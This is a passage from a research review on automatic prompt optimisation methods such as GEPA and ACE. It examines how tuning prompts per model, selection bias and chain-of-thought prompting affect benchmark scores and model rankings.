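To choose a prompt in step 1, GEPA finds which prompts do best on each validation question and drops any prompt that another one matches or beats on every question. It then picks at random from the rest, favouring those that lead on more questions. A prompt with a mediocre average can therefore stay in the pool if it solves a question the others can't. Always picking the prompt with the best average tends to get stuck on small variations of one idea. In tests with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, GEPA's rule gave an average gain of 12.4 points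 across four benchmarks, compared with 6.1 for always picking the best average.

In one of these benchmarks, PUPA, the model must rewrite a user's request so that an outside model can help without learning anything private about the user. The original prompt did little more than state this aim, and it scored 82.3 in the search. A rewrite raised the score to 91.0 by turning the prompt into a page of rules: replace names, dates, places and web addresses with general terms, work out what kind of help the user wants, and explain each change. Another rewrite added cases from the feedback, such as writing "an interdisciplinary health minor" instead of a course code, and the score reached 94.4. The next rewrite raised it by only 0.2 points.

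These rewrites can add facts as well as advice. GEPA always instructs the rewriting model to collect "niche and domain specific factual information" and put it in the prompt, because the model under test may not have it later. One late version of the privacy prompt gives a person's name, apparently copied from a training request, as an example of what to remove. A tuned prompt can therefore supply knowledge that the model doesn't have. When it does, the test no longer measures only what the model learned in training, even if it involves no search or documents.

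Tuning was fairly cheap. With GPT-4.1 Mini, a small commercial model, GEPA cost $86 for all six benchmarks and MIPROv2 cost $76. The model's average score rose from 53.0 to 65.2 with GEPA, 59.1 with TextGrad and 58.7 with MIPROv2. With Qwen3 8B, GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051 runs per benchmark, where a run is one attempt at a question.

The largest gain, from 38 to 69 on HotpotQA, came in a system that searches Wikipedia in several steps. Gains were smaller on the two mathematics benchmarks, where the model answers in one request. Scores rose from 58.2 to 64.1 on LiveBench-Math and from 49.3 to 59.3 on AIME-2025, a school competition. AIME-2025 has only 30 questions, each of which Agrawal and colleagues asked five times, so a gain of ten points equals three questions.

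Tuning sometimes lowered scores. MIPROv2 reduced Qwen3 8B's score on AIME-2025 from 27.3 to 20.0. A variant of GEPA that merges successful prompts reduced the same model's score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, from 36.9 to 28.2. IFBench's test questions use types of instruction that were absent from the tuning data, so tuning probably produced rules that suited the old types but interfered with the new ones.

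### Agentic Context Engineering: a growing set of notes

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, argue that prompt optimisers tend to produce short, general advice and lose details that matter in specialised work. Their context optimisation method, ACE, builds up a long list of notes on strategies, common mistakes and how to use particular tools.

The method uses a language model in three roles. The Generator attempts a task using the current notes and marks which ones helped or misled it. The Reflector studies the attempt and its result to extract lessons. The Curator turns the lessons into short entries. An ordinary program then adds the entries to the notes, updates a count of how often each has helped or harmed, and removes near-duplicates. Zhang and colleagues used the same model in all three roles, so a stronger critic couldn't pass its knowledge to a weaker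 model.

They add entries one at a time because rewriting the whole text can delete most of it. In a test of an earlier method, in which a model rewrites all its notes at each step, accuracy was 66.7% when the notes were 18,282 tokens long. At the next step, the model cut the notes to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had achieved without notes.

ACE's main test was AppWorld, where an agent completes tasks in simulated apps such as email. The open model DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 42.4 with the standard prompt, 46.4 after tuning with GEPA and 59.4 with ACE. It still averaged 57.2 when ACE had no correct answers to learn from, because code that fails to run is itself useful feedback.

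Other tasks give no such signal. On FiNER, a task of labelling items in financial documents, ACE raised accuracy from 70.7% to 78.3% when it had the correct answers, but only to 71.1% without them. When ACE kept updating its notes during the test without correct answers, accuracy fell to 67.3%. Without a reliable way to tell good attempts from bad ones, ACE accumulates wrong lessons in its notes.

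Updating notes during a test also changes what the score measures. The model answers each question before learning from it, so it can't copy the answer from its notes. But notes from earlier questions help it answer later ones, and the score may depend on the order of the questions. The score measures how well a system improves over a series of tasks, so it isn't comparable with the score of a model that answers each question independently.

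On AppWorld, ACE needed 357 runs and 2.6 hours of tuning, compared with 1,434 runs and 15 hours for GEPA. ACE's notes make each later request longer, but services that store and reuse repeated text reduce the expense. In a test with GPT-5.1, this reuse cut the cost of input by 82.6%.

| Method | What it needs | Example of the cost | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextGrad | Questions with answers, and a critic model | 36 training answers and about 1,200 validation answers | A rewritten instruction |
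| Bootstrapped search | Questions with final answers | Up to 1,600 validation answers | The original instruction with exemplars |
| MIPROv2 | Questions with final answers, and a proposer model | $76 for six benchmarks | A new instruction with exemplars |
| GEPA | Questions with answers and, ideally, written feedback | $86 for six benchmarks | A detailed instruction |
| ACE | Tasks with answers or other reliable feedback | 357 runs on AppWorld | A long list of notes |

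### Does a prompt tuned for one model help another?

A prompt tuned on one model often helps another, but usually less than it helps the original model. Agrawal and colleagues tuned prompts on Qwen3 8B and gave them to GPT-4.1 Mini unchanged. GPT-4.1 Mini's average score rose by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts that the optimizer GEPA had tuned on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. The prompts from Qwen3 8B also did better than those that two other optimizers, TextGrad and MIPROv2, had tuned for GPT-4.1 Mini.

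Other experiments found less transfer. *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) compares four models on four kinds of programming task. A model gained 3.5 points on average from its own prompt and 1.3 from another model's. The difference depended on the task. When the models had to predict which error a program would raise, their own prompts added 6.0 points and other models' prompts added 4.4. When they had to work out a program's input, their own prompts added 3.5 points, while other models' prompts lowered their scores by 0.7.

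A prompt tuned to one model can also lower another model's accuracy. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) covers 49 transfers of prompts between models on chess puzzles. Average accuracy rose in 31 of them, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. Even a prompt from a weaker model raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V4 Pro, from 14.5% to 17.6%. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), borrowed prompts lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average on ANLI, a test of whether one text follows from another. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) reports that prompts tuned on DeepSeek-V3 usually helped Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 too, though by less, and that a few did worse than the starting prompt.

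A plausible explanation for the pattern is that a tuned prompt contains both information about the task, such as the advice to search for whatever the first search missed, which any capable model can use, and corrections for one model's habits, which another model may not share. The balance differs between tasks. In *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), creative writing prompts from two other models gave Qwen3 1.7B only 64–67% of the gain in variety that it got from its own prompts. Long sets of notes have the same problem. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) presents a successor to ACE whose notes lose 4–7% less when they move from strong models to weak ones.

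Because the gains from tuning transfer only partly to other models, a standardised prompt developed on one model gives that model an advantage over the others. In the programming tests, this advantage would average about two points.

### Why the winning prompt looks better than it is

Suppose an evaluator tries 16 prompts on 100 validation questions, as in the bootstrapped searches of Aali and colleagues, and that all 16 are equally good, with a true accuracy of 70%. Each measured score has a standard error of

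√(0.70 × 0.30 / 100) ≈ 0.046

or 4.6 points. Some prompts will score above 70% by luck and some below. The evaluator picks the highest, which is probably one of the luckiest. For 16 independent scores with a normal distribution, the highest is on average 1.77 standard errors above the mean. The winner will therefore look about 1.77 × 4.6 ≈ 8 points too good, and the evaluator will record an accuracy of around 78%. If the original prompt scored 70%, the search appears to have gained eight points when it has gained nothing.

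The errors are unlikely to be independent, because all 16 prompts are tested on the same questions. If the questions happen to be easy, every score goes up, which doesn't help one prompt beat another. The bias comes only from the part of the error that differs between prompts. The standard deviation of that part is the standard error times √(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the errors. With a correlation of 0.75, this is 2.3 points, half the standard error of 4.6, and the bias falls to about 4 points.

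The same calculation gives the bias for other searches among equally good prompts:

| Prompts tried | 100 questions, independent errors | 100 questions, correlation 0.75 | 400 questions, correlation 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6 points | 1.3 points | 0.6 points |
| 16 | 8.1 points | 4.0 points | 2.0 points |
| 100 | 11.5 points | 5.7 points | 2.9 points |

The bias grows slowly with the number of prompts, and quadrupling the number of questions halves it. It is also smaller when one prompt is clearly the best, since that prompt would score highest even without luck.

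Held-out data removes this bias. The winning prompt was lucky on the validation questions, but that luck doesn't carry over to new questions, where its expected score is 70%. Aali and colleagues kept their test questions out of the search for this reason. This works only if the evaluator uses the test set once. An evaluator who changes the search after a disappointing result and tests again is choosing between prompts by their test scores.

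A clean test set doesn't correct for a poor choice of prompt, which is more likely when the validation set is small. Aali and colleagues had 35 validation questions for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. At 70% accuracy, the standard error would be 7.7 percentage points, so the search could easily miss a prompt five points better than the one it chose.

Held-out data also doesn't correct for a bad starting prompt, which can make any gain look impressive. Agrawal and colleagues showed how bad a prompt can be by running GEPA in reverse, searching for text that would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on competition mathematics without removing or contradicting the instructions. The prompt they found added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. On AIME-2025 problems that the search hadn't used, accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its replies with the placeholder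 for the answer instead of the answer. Readers therefore learn little from an improvement over a baseline unless the evaluator also shows the baseline prompt.

### How many examples does a few-shot prompt really use?

Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, raise a problem that remains even when the final test uses fresh questions. Researchers were then reporting that language models could learn a task from a handful of examples, but many had chosen the prompt or other settings by checking results on a much larger labelled set. The whole procedure therefore used many more examples than the model was shown.

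Perez and colleagues tested how well prompts can be chosen using only the few examples that a real few-shot learner would have. They tried cross-validation, which hides some of the examples and checks how well the model predicts them from the rest, and a method that measures how well the model predicts each example from those before it. On average, both methods did only slightly better than picking a prompt at random, and much worse than choosing with a large labelled set. The researchers concluded that earlier work had substantially overestimated how well models learn from a few examples.

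Present-day tuning can also draw on far more data than the prompt shows. In the bootstrapped searches by Aali and colleagues, a GSM8K prompt had at most three exemplars, but the optimiser could use 6,725 training questions and 100 validation questions. Calling that prompt "three-shot" is accurate, but it misleads readers about how much data was available to tune it.

The argument concerns what the score is evidence for, not whether the score is correct. A company that has 500 labelled invoices and wants to know which model will best process the next ones has good reason to use all 500 for tuning and testing, but it shouldn't describe the result as few-shot learning. The experiments also used models from 2021 or earlier, which relied heavily on examples in the prompt. A current model can often do a task from a plain description, which someone can write without labelled data. The objection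 applies again if they try several descriptions on labelled questions and keep the best.

### How often does the "best" prompt change?

In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested how reliably an evaluator can identify the best prompt. They wrote 20 prompts for GSM8K and 20 for MMLU and ran them on three small open models. For each model and task, they drew five random samples each of 50, 100 and 200 questions and ranked the prompts on each sample.

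The table gives the results for samples of 200 questions. The rank correlation is Spearman's rho, averaged over all pairs of samples.

| Model | Task | Rank correlation between samples | Different winners in five samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | GSM8K | 0.88 | 3 |
| Mistral 7B | MMLU | 0.60 | 5 |
| Phi-3 Mini | GSM8K | 0.91 | 3 |
| Phi-3 Mini | MMLU | 0.82 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 0.67 | 3 |
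| Qwen2.5 7B | MMLU | 0.86 | 4 |

Two samples can rank prompts in a similar order and still disagree about which prompt is best. For Qwen2.5 on MMLU, the rankings of the 20 prompts were highly correlated between samples, but five samples produced four different winners. Across all the models, tasks and sample sizes, two samples agreed on the best prompt only 19% of the time, compared with 5% if winners were picked at random.

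Both results make sense if the set contains some clearly bad prompts and several good ones with almost the same accuracy. The bad prompts rank last in every sample, which keeps the correlation high, while small differences between the sampled questions determine which good prompt ranks first. Choosing the wrong one of two nearly equal prompts lowers accuracy only slightly. However, the "best prompt" an evaluator finds for a model is often one of several nearly equal prompts, and another sample of questions would have put a different one first.

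Du and colleagues suggest penalising prompts whose scores vary a lot. For a prompt with an average score s̄ and a standard deviation σ over K samples, they compute

s̄ − σ/√K

and choose the prompt with the highest result. Suppose that over four samples one prompt averages 72% with a standard deviation of 8 points, and another averages 70% with a standard deviation of 2. They get 68 and 69, so the steadier prompt wins. To test the rule, Du and colleagues chose a prompt using four samples and measured its accuracy on the fifth. Compared with choosing by the average alone, accuracy was higher in six of the 18 combinations of model, task and sample size, lower in four and the same in eight. That is weak evidence for the rule, though it costs nothing to apply once the scores exist.

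An optimiser can also select for stability during the search. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues, 2026) tunes prompts for extracting information from medical records. The researchers use a model to paraphrase each candidate prompt, then measure the flip rate, the share of answers that change between the candidate and its paraphrases. The search maximises a weighted sum of accuracy and stability. This made answers change less often, sometimes with a small loss of accuracy, which may be acceptable to a hospital whose staff will edit the prompt later.

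The loop in their method measures accuracy on what they call a held-out evaluation set, then uses the errors it finds there to write the next prompt. Because these questions guide the search, they are validation questions despite the label, and an unbiased score for the final prompt would have to come from questions the search did not use.

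## Does tuning the prompt for each model change which model comes out ahead?

Tuning the prompt raises most models' scores, but it changes a ranking only if a lower-scoring model gains enough to overtake a higher-scoring one. Both tuning and chance can do this more easily when the models' scores start close together.

### Five models on eight datasets

In July 2025, Sadjoli and colleagues published a comparison of five models from 2024. Three are closed (A, B and C) and two are open (D, with 8 billion parameters, and E, with 123 billion). They withheld the models' names for confidentiality. Three of their eight datasets are public. The other five are internal ones from business software and cover request routing, questions about product documentation, product advice for users, database queries and data extraction from delivery notes.

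Every model first answered with the same prompt. TextGrad then rewrote the instruction for each model separately, with GPT-4o as the critic throughout. Tuning changed the top-scoring model on five of the eight datasets and broke a tie for first place on two others. On the product-advice task, model C led at 68.2% with the shared prompt, and model E came fourth at 60.5%. After tuning, E came first at 71.3% and C came last at 64.9%.

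To measure how far the whole order changed, the researchers used Kendall's tau. Take every pair of models and check whether the same one is ahead in both rankings. If S pairs keep their order, R pairs reverse and there are no ties, then

τ = (S − R) / (S + R)

Five models make ten pairs, so each reversed pair lowers tau by 0.2. Tau is 1 if nothing changes, 0 if half the pairs reverse and −1 if the whole order turns upside down. The GSM8K scores make a good example:

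| Model | Shared prompt | Tuned instruction |
|---|---|---|
| A | 83.3% | 82.0% |
| B | 85.0% | 89.7% |
| C | 80.7% | 85.7% |
| D | 81.3% | 93.0% |
| E | 81.3% | 88.7% |

Model A fell below C, D and E, which makes three reversed pairs, and D overtook B, which makes four. Five pairs kept their order. D and E were tied with the shared prompt, so only nine pairs had an order before tuning, while all ten had one afterwards. The version of tau that allows for ties divides by the geometric mean of those two numbers:

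τ = (5 − 4) / √(9 × 10) ≈ 0.11

These are the results for all eight datasets:

| Dataset | Test questions | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 300 | 0.11 |
| OpenbookQA | 500 | −0.11 |
| MMLU (five subjects) | 833 | 0.40 |
| Database queries | 56 | 0.00 |
| Request routing | 158 | 0.95 |
| Product documentation | 61 | 0.53 |
| Product advice | 74 | −0.40 |
| Delivery notes | 96 | 0.40 |

The mean is 0.23. When the researchers tuned exemplars as well as instructions, on the three public datasets only, it was 0.36.

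### How much of the reordering could be chance?

If tuning shuffled the models completely at random, tau would average 0, with a variance that depends only on the number of models n:

Var(τ) = 2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1))

For five models this variance is 30/180, or 1/6, so the standard deviation is about 0.41. A single value of tau is therefore very weak evidence that two rankings agree. Of the 120 possible orders of five models, 29 have a tau of at least 0.4 with any given order, so a random order would reach 0.4 about a quarter of the time. If the eight datasets are independent, the standard deviation of their mean tau is 0.41/√8 ≈ 0.14, which puts the observed mean of 0.23 about 1.6 standard deviations above zero. The ranking with the shared prompt predicted the tuned ranking weakly at best, and may not have predicted it at all.

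A low tau still doesn't show that tuning caused the changes, because noise reorders similar models too. Suppose the true accuracies of two models differ by one standard error of the difference between their scores. A single test will put them in the right order 84% of the time, and two independent tests will agree on the order only 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²). OpenbookQA has several pairs like this. The tuned scores of all five models lie between 94.8% and 97.2%. On 500 questions, if the scores are independent, the standard error of a difference is

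√(2 × 0.96 × 0.04 / 500) ≈ 0.012

or 1.2 points, so much of that order could be luck.

Searching for a better prompt adds noise, because a new prompt can change many more answers than the net change in score. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), tuning moved the score on a legal test by one question out of 49, but between 13 and 17 questions changed from right to wrong or the reverse. If 15 results change and each is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the net change has a standard deviation of √15 ≈ 3.9 questions, or 8 percentage points on a test of that length. Three of the internal datasets in the table are about as short.

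Sadjoli and colleagues ran each search only once, so they can't say how much of the reordering would happen again. A second search for every model would help show this. If the two tuned rankings agreed with each other no more than they agreed with the untuned one, a tau of 0.23 would mostly reflect an unstable search.

Two of the datasets also have problems. The published tuned scores for MMLU are identical to those for GSM8K for all five models. This must be a copying error, because no whole number of correct answers out of 833 gives 93.00%. The printed scores give a tau of 0.20, so the reported 0.40 was probably calculated from the correct scores. For database queries, the 56 test examples include those the optimiser learned from, so the tuned scores on that task are not held-out scores.

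### Tuning often repaired the answer format

Some changes in that experiment are too large to be noise, and several of them come from how the models formatted their answers. On GSM8K, the scoring program takes the last whole number in the reply as the answer. In one reply, model D correctly found that Tom has 91 trees left but ended the sentence with "after 10 years", so the program recorded 10. The tuned prompt told D to highlight its final answer at the end, and D's accuracy rose from 81.3% to 93.0%. D has only 8 billion parameters, and it may have come first as much because the larger models were still making format errors as because of its own arithmetic.

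Tuning the prompt raised Model B's score on delivery notes from 24.6% to 73.1%. In the example the researchers print, B had returned "null" where the data should have been, and the tuned prompt corrected this. Model A's score on OpenbookQA rose from 66.4% to 96.8%. The scoring program for that test looks for a letter after the word "Answer:", and A scored 97.4% when the researchers only added random exemplars to the original prompt, so its first score was presumably low because of how it formatted its answers.

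A prompt that fixes badly formatted replies is useful to a company whose software can't read them. But in a comparison of mathematical ability, these formatting failures are measurement errors. A clearer shared prompt or a scoring program that accepts more answer formats might have removed many of them without any tuning. Random exemplars alone raised model D's score on GSM8K to 92.0%, one point below its tuned score.

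Tuning also lowered some scores. When the optimiser chose the exemplars too, model C fell from 92.7% to 82.3% on GSM8K and model A fell from 97.4% to 85.4% on OpenbookQA. Both drops changed the rankings, but a more careful search would probably have kept the original prompt.

On the product-documentation and product-advice tasks, GPT-4o both criticised the prompts and graded the answers. Some of the gains on these tasks could come from prompts that produce answers GPT-4o rates highly but human users might not.

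### How much does tuning add to one good shared prompt?

Comparing tuned prompts only with a plain, untuned one can't show whether the tuning was necessary. In *Structured Prompting Enables More Robust, Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) also tested prompts that fall between the two. They ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and o3 Mini on seven HELM benchmarks, four of them medical, and tested each model with five prompting methods. The first was HELM's plain prompt. The next two put the same instruction into the layout of DSPy, a software library for building prompts, one with a request to write out reasoning first and one without. The last two used optimisers to tune a prompt to each model.

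| Method | Same prompt for every model? | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HELM prompt | Yes | 64.6% |
| DSPy layout | Yes | 64.9% |
| DSPy layout with chain-of-thought | Yes | 68.5% |
| Bootstrapped search | No | 68.6% |
| MIPROv2 | No | 68.6% |

Nearly all of the gain came from using a shared prompt that let the models reason. Tuning the prompt to each model added a tenth of a point. An expanded version of the study, with six models, shows the same pattern. Average accuracy rose from 61.4% to 66.2% with the shared chain-of-thought prompt and to 66.3% with the optimisers.

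The average combines gains and losses. On MMLU-Pro, bootstrapped search raised GPT-4o's score from 67.6% with the shared chain-of-thought prompt to 71.1%. On GPQA, it lowered the score from 52.5% to 49.3%, and MIPROv2 lowered it to 47.8%. The tuned prompts were on average about 1,700 tokens longer than HELM's, while the chain-of-thought prompt was 164 tokens longer.

Aali and colleagues report that rankings changed on three of the seven benchmarks when they compared the models' best scores. The table shows these three reversals with 95% confidence intervals. In MedCalc-Bench, the model must calculate a medical value from a patient's notes. In the expanded version of the paper, rankings changed on five of the seven benchmarks, and the average gain was 6% under each model's best method.

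| Benchmark | Model | HELM prompt | Shared chain-of-thought prompt | Best of the five methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3 ± 2.7 | 79.7 ± 2.5 | 80.6 ± 2.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | o3 Mini | 77.1 ± 3.1 | 76.2 ± 3.1 | 78.4 ± 3.1 |
| GSM8K | GPT-4o | 81.1 ± 2.5 | 90.7 ± 1.8 | 90.7 ± 1.8 |
| GSM8K | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84.0 ± 2.3 | 83.1 ± 2.4 | 84.2 ± 2.3 |
| MedCalc-Bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.0 ± 2.5 | 35.3 ± 3.0 | 35.3 ± 3.0 |
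| MedCalc-Bench | o3 Mini | 34.0 ± 3.0 | 34.2 ± 3.0 | 34.7 ± 3.0 |

All three reversals are already there with the shared chain-of-thought prompt, so none of them needed tuning. What they have in common is a model that gained from being asked to reason and another that didn't. (In two of the three, the other model was o3 Mini, which reasons before it replies whatever the prompt.)

None of the three ranking flips turned a clear lead for one model into a clear lead for the other. On MMLU-Pro, Claude and o3 Mini were close under both conditions. On GSM8K, Gemini's 2.9-point lead, which could be chance, became a solid 6.5-point lead for GPT-4o. On MedCalc-Bench, o3 Mini lost a solid 13-point lead and ended up level with Claude. The last change matters most to anyone choosing a model, though "ranking flip" describes it badly because the final difference is only 0.6 points.

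In the published tables, tuning the prompt rarely changed the order of models that were already using chain-of-thought prompting. The tables cover six pairs of models (from four models), seven benchmarks and two optimisers, giving 84 comparisons between tuned prompts and the shared chain-of-thought prompt. Leaving aside a few ties, the order reversed in two of them, both under bootstrapped search and between models never more than 1.1 points apart. Switching from HELM's prompt to the shared chain-of-thought prompt reversed four of 42 pairs.

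### Picking the best method by its test score

Aali and colleagues call a model's highest score across the five methods its "ceiling", and they picked it from the test results themselves. Each score is a fair estimate taken alone, but the highest of the five has the same upward bias as the winning prompt in a search. If five methods are equally good and their errors are independent, the best score will on average be 1.16 standard errors too high. For a model that scores about 35% on the 1,000 questions of MedCalc-Bench, that is

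1.16 × √(0.35 × 0.65 / 1,000) ≈ 0.017

or 1.7 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, it is about 0.9 points. The bias raises both models' scores, so it partly cancels when one compares them, but a lead of 0.6 points is too small to rely on. The average gain in the "ceiling" is also somewhat exaggerated. The comparisons under the shared chain-of-thought prompt don't have this problem, because nobody chose that prompt by its results on each model.

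### Why reasoning may make the prompt matter less

Aali and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for the small effect of tuning. Given a question x and a prompt p, the model writes some reasoning r and then an answer y. The probability of an answer is a sum over all the reasoning that the model might write:

P(y | x, p) = Σ P(r | x, p) · P(y | x, r, p)

A different prompt makes some lines of reasoning more likely and others less. If many of them lead to the same answer, the probability of that answer changes less than the reasoning does. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.80 and the most common wrong answer with probability 0.15. A new prompt would have to move more than 0.325 of probability from the right answer to the wrong one to make the wrong answer the more likely of the two.

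This argument is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. One of its assumptions is that the prompt has no further influence on the answer once the reasoning is written. Another is that reasoning widens the gap between the right answer and the wrong ones, which Aali and colleagues assert without measuring.

It also can't fully explain why their results differ from those of Sadjoli and colleagues. The mean tau between the rankings under HELM's prompt and MIPROv2, computed from the published tables, is about 0.80, far above 0.23. But Sadjoli and colleagues' original GSM8K prompt already told the models to solve the problem step by step, and the ranking still changed a great deal. Format errors and near-ties probably account for much of the difference.

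### When only one model gets its best prompt

Tuning affects a ranking more predictably when only one competitor does it. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) studied this in *One prompt is not enough* with embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a program, such as a search engine, can find texts with similar meanings. Many current embedding models take a short instruction that describes the task. The main leaderboard, MTEB, runs each model with a single instruction per task, which the model's developer may supply.

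Kostiuk and Enevoldsen tested six open models on 11 datasets. Three language models each wrote 15 instructions per dataset, and removing near-duplicates left between 38 and 45. The researchers combined the results into one ranking with a Borda count, which gives a model points on each dataset for the models it beats.

With the default instructions, the model bge-large came fifth. When it used its best instruction on each dataset and the others kept their defaults, it came third. When one model used its best instructions and all the others used their worst, any of the six could come first, including bge-small, which normally came last. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen acknowledge that ordinary competition doesn't work like this, since developers can't choose their rivals' prompts. But a company that publishes a comparison of its own model with others controls every prompt in it.

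Most of the models had leaderboard scores above their median score across the instructions tested. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen compare this to p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report the one that worked. They add that this need not be deliberate, because a developer may simply submit the instruction that did best during development. But some default instructions were unusually bad. For example, the three BGE models scored well below their typical level with theirs on a test of sentiment in tweets.

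Neither arrangement gives all six models their best instructions, so the experiment shows how unequal tuning affects a ranking but not how equal tuning would. The models are also small, with at most 0.6 billion parameters, and they don't generate text. The instruction could matter less for larger models.

### Models from 2026

The evidence from standard benchmarks comes from language models released in 2024 and early 2025. The nearest thing to a replication on newer models uses chess puzzles. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* applied six optimisers to eight models, with three runs of each, and tested the results on 559 puzzles that the optimisers had not seen. The three strongest models had these scores:

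| Model | Basic prompt | GEPA | Bootstrapped search | Best optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor | 31.9% | 32.2% | 30.6% | 32.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7% | 31.5% | 31.7% (prompt unchanged) | No gain |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3% | 27.0% | 33.2% | 33.9% |

After tuning, Flash Lite went from third to first. Its 7.6-point gain is far larger than the variation between runs, but its final 1.1-point lead over Muse Spark is not, so we can safely conclude only that tuning closed the gap. That would still affect which model to buy, because Flash Lite cost about a tenth as much to run as either of the others with the basic prompt.

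Two of the optimisers only collect solved puzzles as exemplars, and they raised Flash Lite's score by 6 and 7 points. They don't use Gemini 3.5 Flash, which wrote the new instructions for every model, so these gains can't come from Gemini 3.5 Flash writing better instructions for a model from its own family.

The choice of optimiser mattered more. Flash Lite overtook the two models ahead of it under four of the six optimisers, but stayed third under GEPA and under COPRO, which rewrites only the instruction. An evaluator who used only GEPA, a reasonable choice because it improved the most models, would have reported no change at the top. When each model used its best optimiser, the five weaker models kept their order, so of the 28 pairs among the eight models, only the two pairing Flash Lite with the models it overtook were reversed.

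In a smaller study of agents that search code for security flaws, tuning the prompts did not change the order of the models on either of two tests. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) compared GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 on real vulnerabilities from Airbnb's own software. After one round of automatic prompt improvement, GPT-5.5 still found the most flaws in proposed code changes (57% of 40 cases, with a confidence interval of 42% to 72%), and Sonnet 4.6 still found the most in whole repositories (69% of 49 cases, with an interval of 56% to 81%). With so few cases, the tests could have missed all but a very large difference in how the models responded to the tuning.

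Giving every model a prompt tuned to one of them can distort a comparison far more than an untuned prompt would. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) tested models on correcting grammar with as few edits as possible, using a score that penalises needless corrections more than missed ones. Qwen3-8B scored 50.7 with the original prompt, 52.3 with one tuned to it, and 23.6 with the one tuned to Gemini. In the chess tests, the prompt that most helped Flash Lite lowered the accuracy of five of the other seven models.

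*Beyond the Answer* (2026) describes a similar test with prompts that GEPA had tuned on DeepSeek-V3.2. The tuned prompts raised that model's score to 100% on a set of algebra problems, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better on both of the study's benchmarks with a handwritten prompt that asked it to reason step by step than with the tuned ones. The published percentages are all multiples of 1/36, which suggests that the tests were very short, so small differences between those prompts mean little.

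## Does letting models reason, retry or revise change the comparison?

When Aali and colleagues replaced HELM's plain prompt with one that asked for reasoning, average accuracy rose by about four points, and tuning the prompt to each model added almost nothing more. On other tasks, reasoning helps much more, makes no difference, or lowers accuracy. The effect also differs between models, so asking for reasoning can change their ranking. An evaluator can also let a model revise its answer, or have it answer many times and take the most common answer.

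### What written reasoning adds

A language model passes text through a fixed number of layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. If the model must answer immediately, the whole solution has to fit into those layers. If it writes out its reasoning first, every token it writes becomes part of its input, so later passes through the layers can build on the results of earlier ones. In a puzzle where seven people swap books several times, a model that answers directly must follow every swap in one pass, while a model that writes down who holds what after each swap only has to handle one swap at a time.

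In *What Can't Jev Decide?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the limits of Jev, the commercial model that picks an option without writing text, and of open models that work the same way. In one task, the model reads a log of people joining and leaving projects. Jev was always right about what happened on a given day, but when asked which projects a person belonged to after 16 changes, its accuracy fell to between 53% and 80%, depending on the length of the log. Telling Jev to think step by step made no difference, because it can't write any steps. Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model, scored 77% on logs with two or more changes when it answered in one pass and 96% when it reasoned first.

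After the researchers deleted everyone else's entries from the log, Jev combined all 16 changes correctly every time. It failed when it also had to separate one person's entries from many similar ones, so the number of steps does not fully explain the failures.

Yang and colleagues then used 738 questions from existing tests of practical decisions. Qwen3.8-27B got 646 right in one pass. It got the other 92 wrong in one pass but usually right with reasoning. Every one-pass model was less accurate on those 92 questions than on the 646, by 21 to 38 percentage points. Jev's accuracy was 97.5% on the 646 and 74% on the 92.

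Some of this gap comes from how the researchers chose the questions. The second group contains only questions that Qwen3.8-27B missed without reasoning. Most of the open models are built on Qwen models, so they were likely to miss many of the same questions. The logs are better evidence because a program generated them without reference to any model's mistakes.

Training a model to reason made almost no difference when it had to answer in one pass. The researchers built one of the open models, Kev, in two versions, one from a base model and one from a version of that model trained to think before answering. At the smaller size, the first scored 87.2% and the second 87.4%. At the larger size, both scored 90.1%. Testing a reasoning model only on direct answers therefore leaves out much of what it was trained to do.

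Many tasks need no written reasoning. Deußer and colleagues found that Jev scored between 95% and 99% on judging film reviews, completing everyday sentences and answering school science questions. It also did better on MMLU's calculation-heavy questions than on the rest of MMLU, while two ordinary models answering in one pass did worse on them. One model may recall an answer that another needs several steps to work out, and Deußer and colleagues could not rule out that Jev had memorised the calculation-heavy questions with their answers.

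Before reasoning models became common, *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague et al., 2024) similarly reported that chain-of-thought prompts helped mainly with mathematics and symbolic logic. The paper combined results from more than 100 earlier papers with new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. On MMLU, direct answers were almost as accurate as chain-of-thought answers unless the question or the reply contained an equals sign. In 2025, the Wharton Generative AI Lab reported that asking for step-by-step reasoning brings little or no benefit to models that already reason before they reply, and makes them slower. For these models, the reasoning mode now matters more than whether the prompt asks for reasoning.

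### Turning reasoning mode on and off

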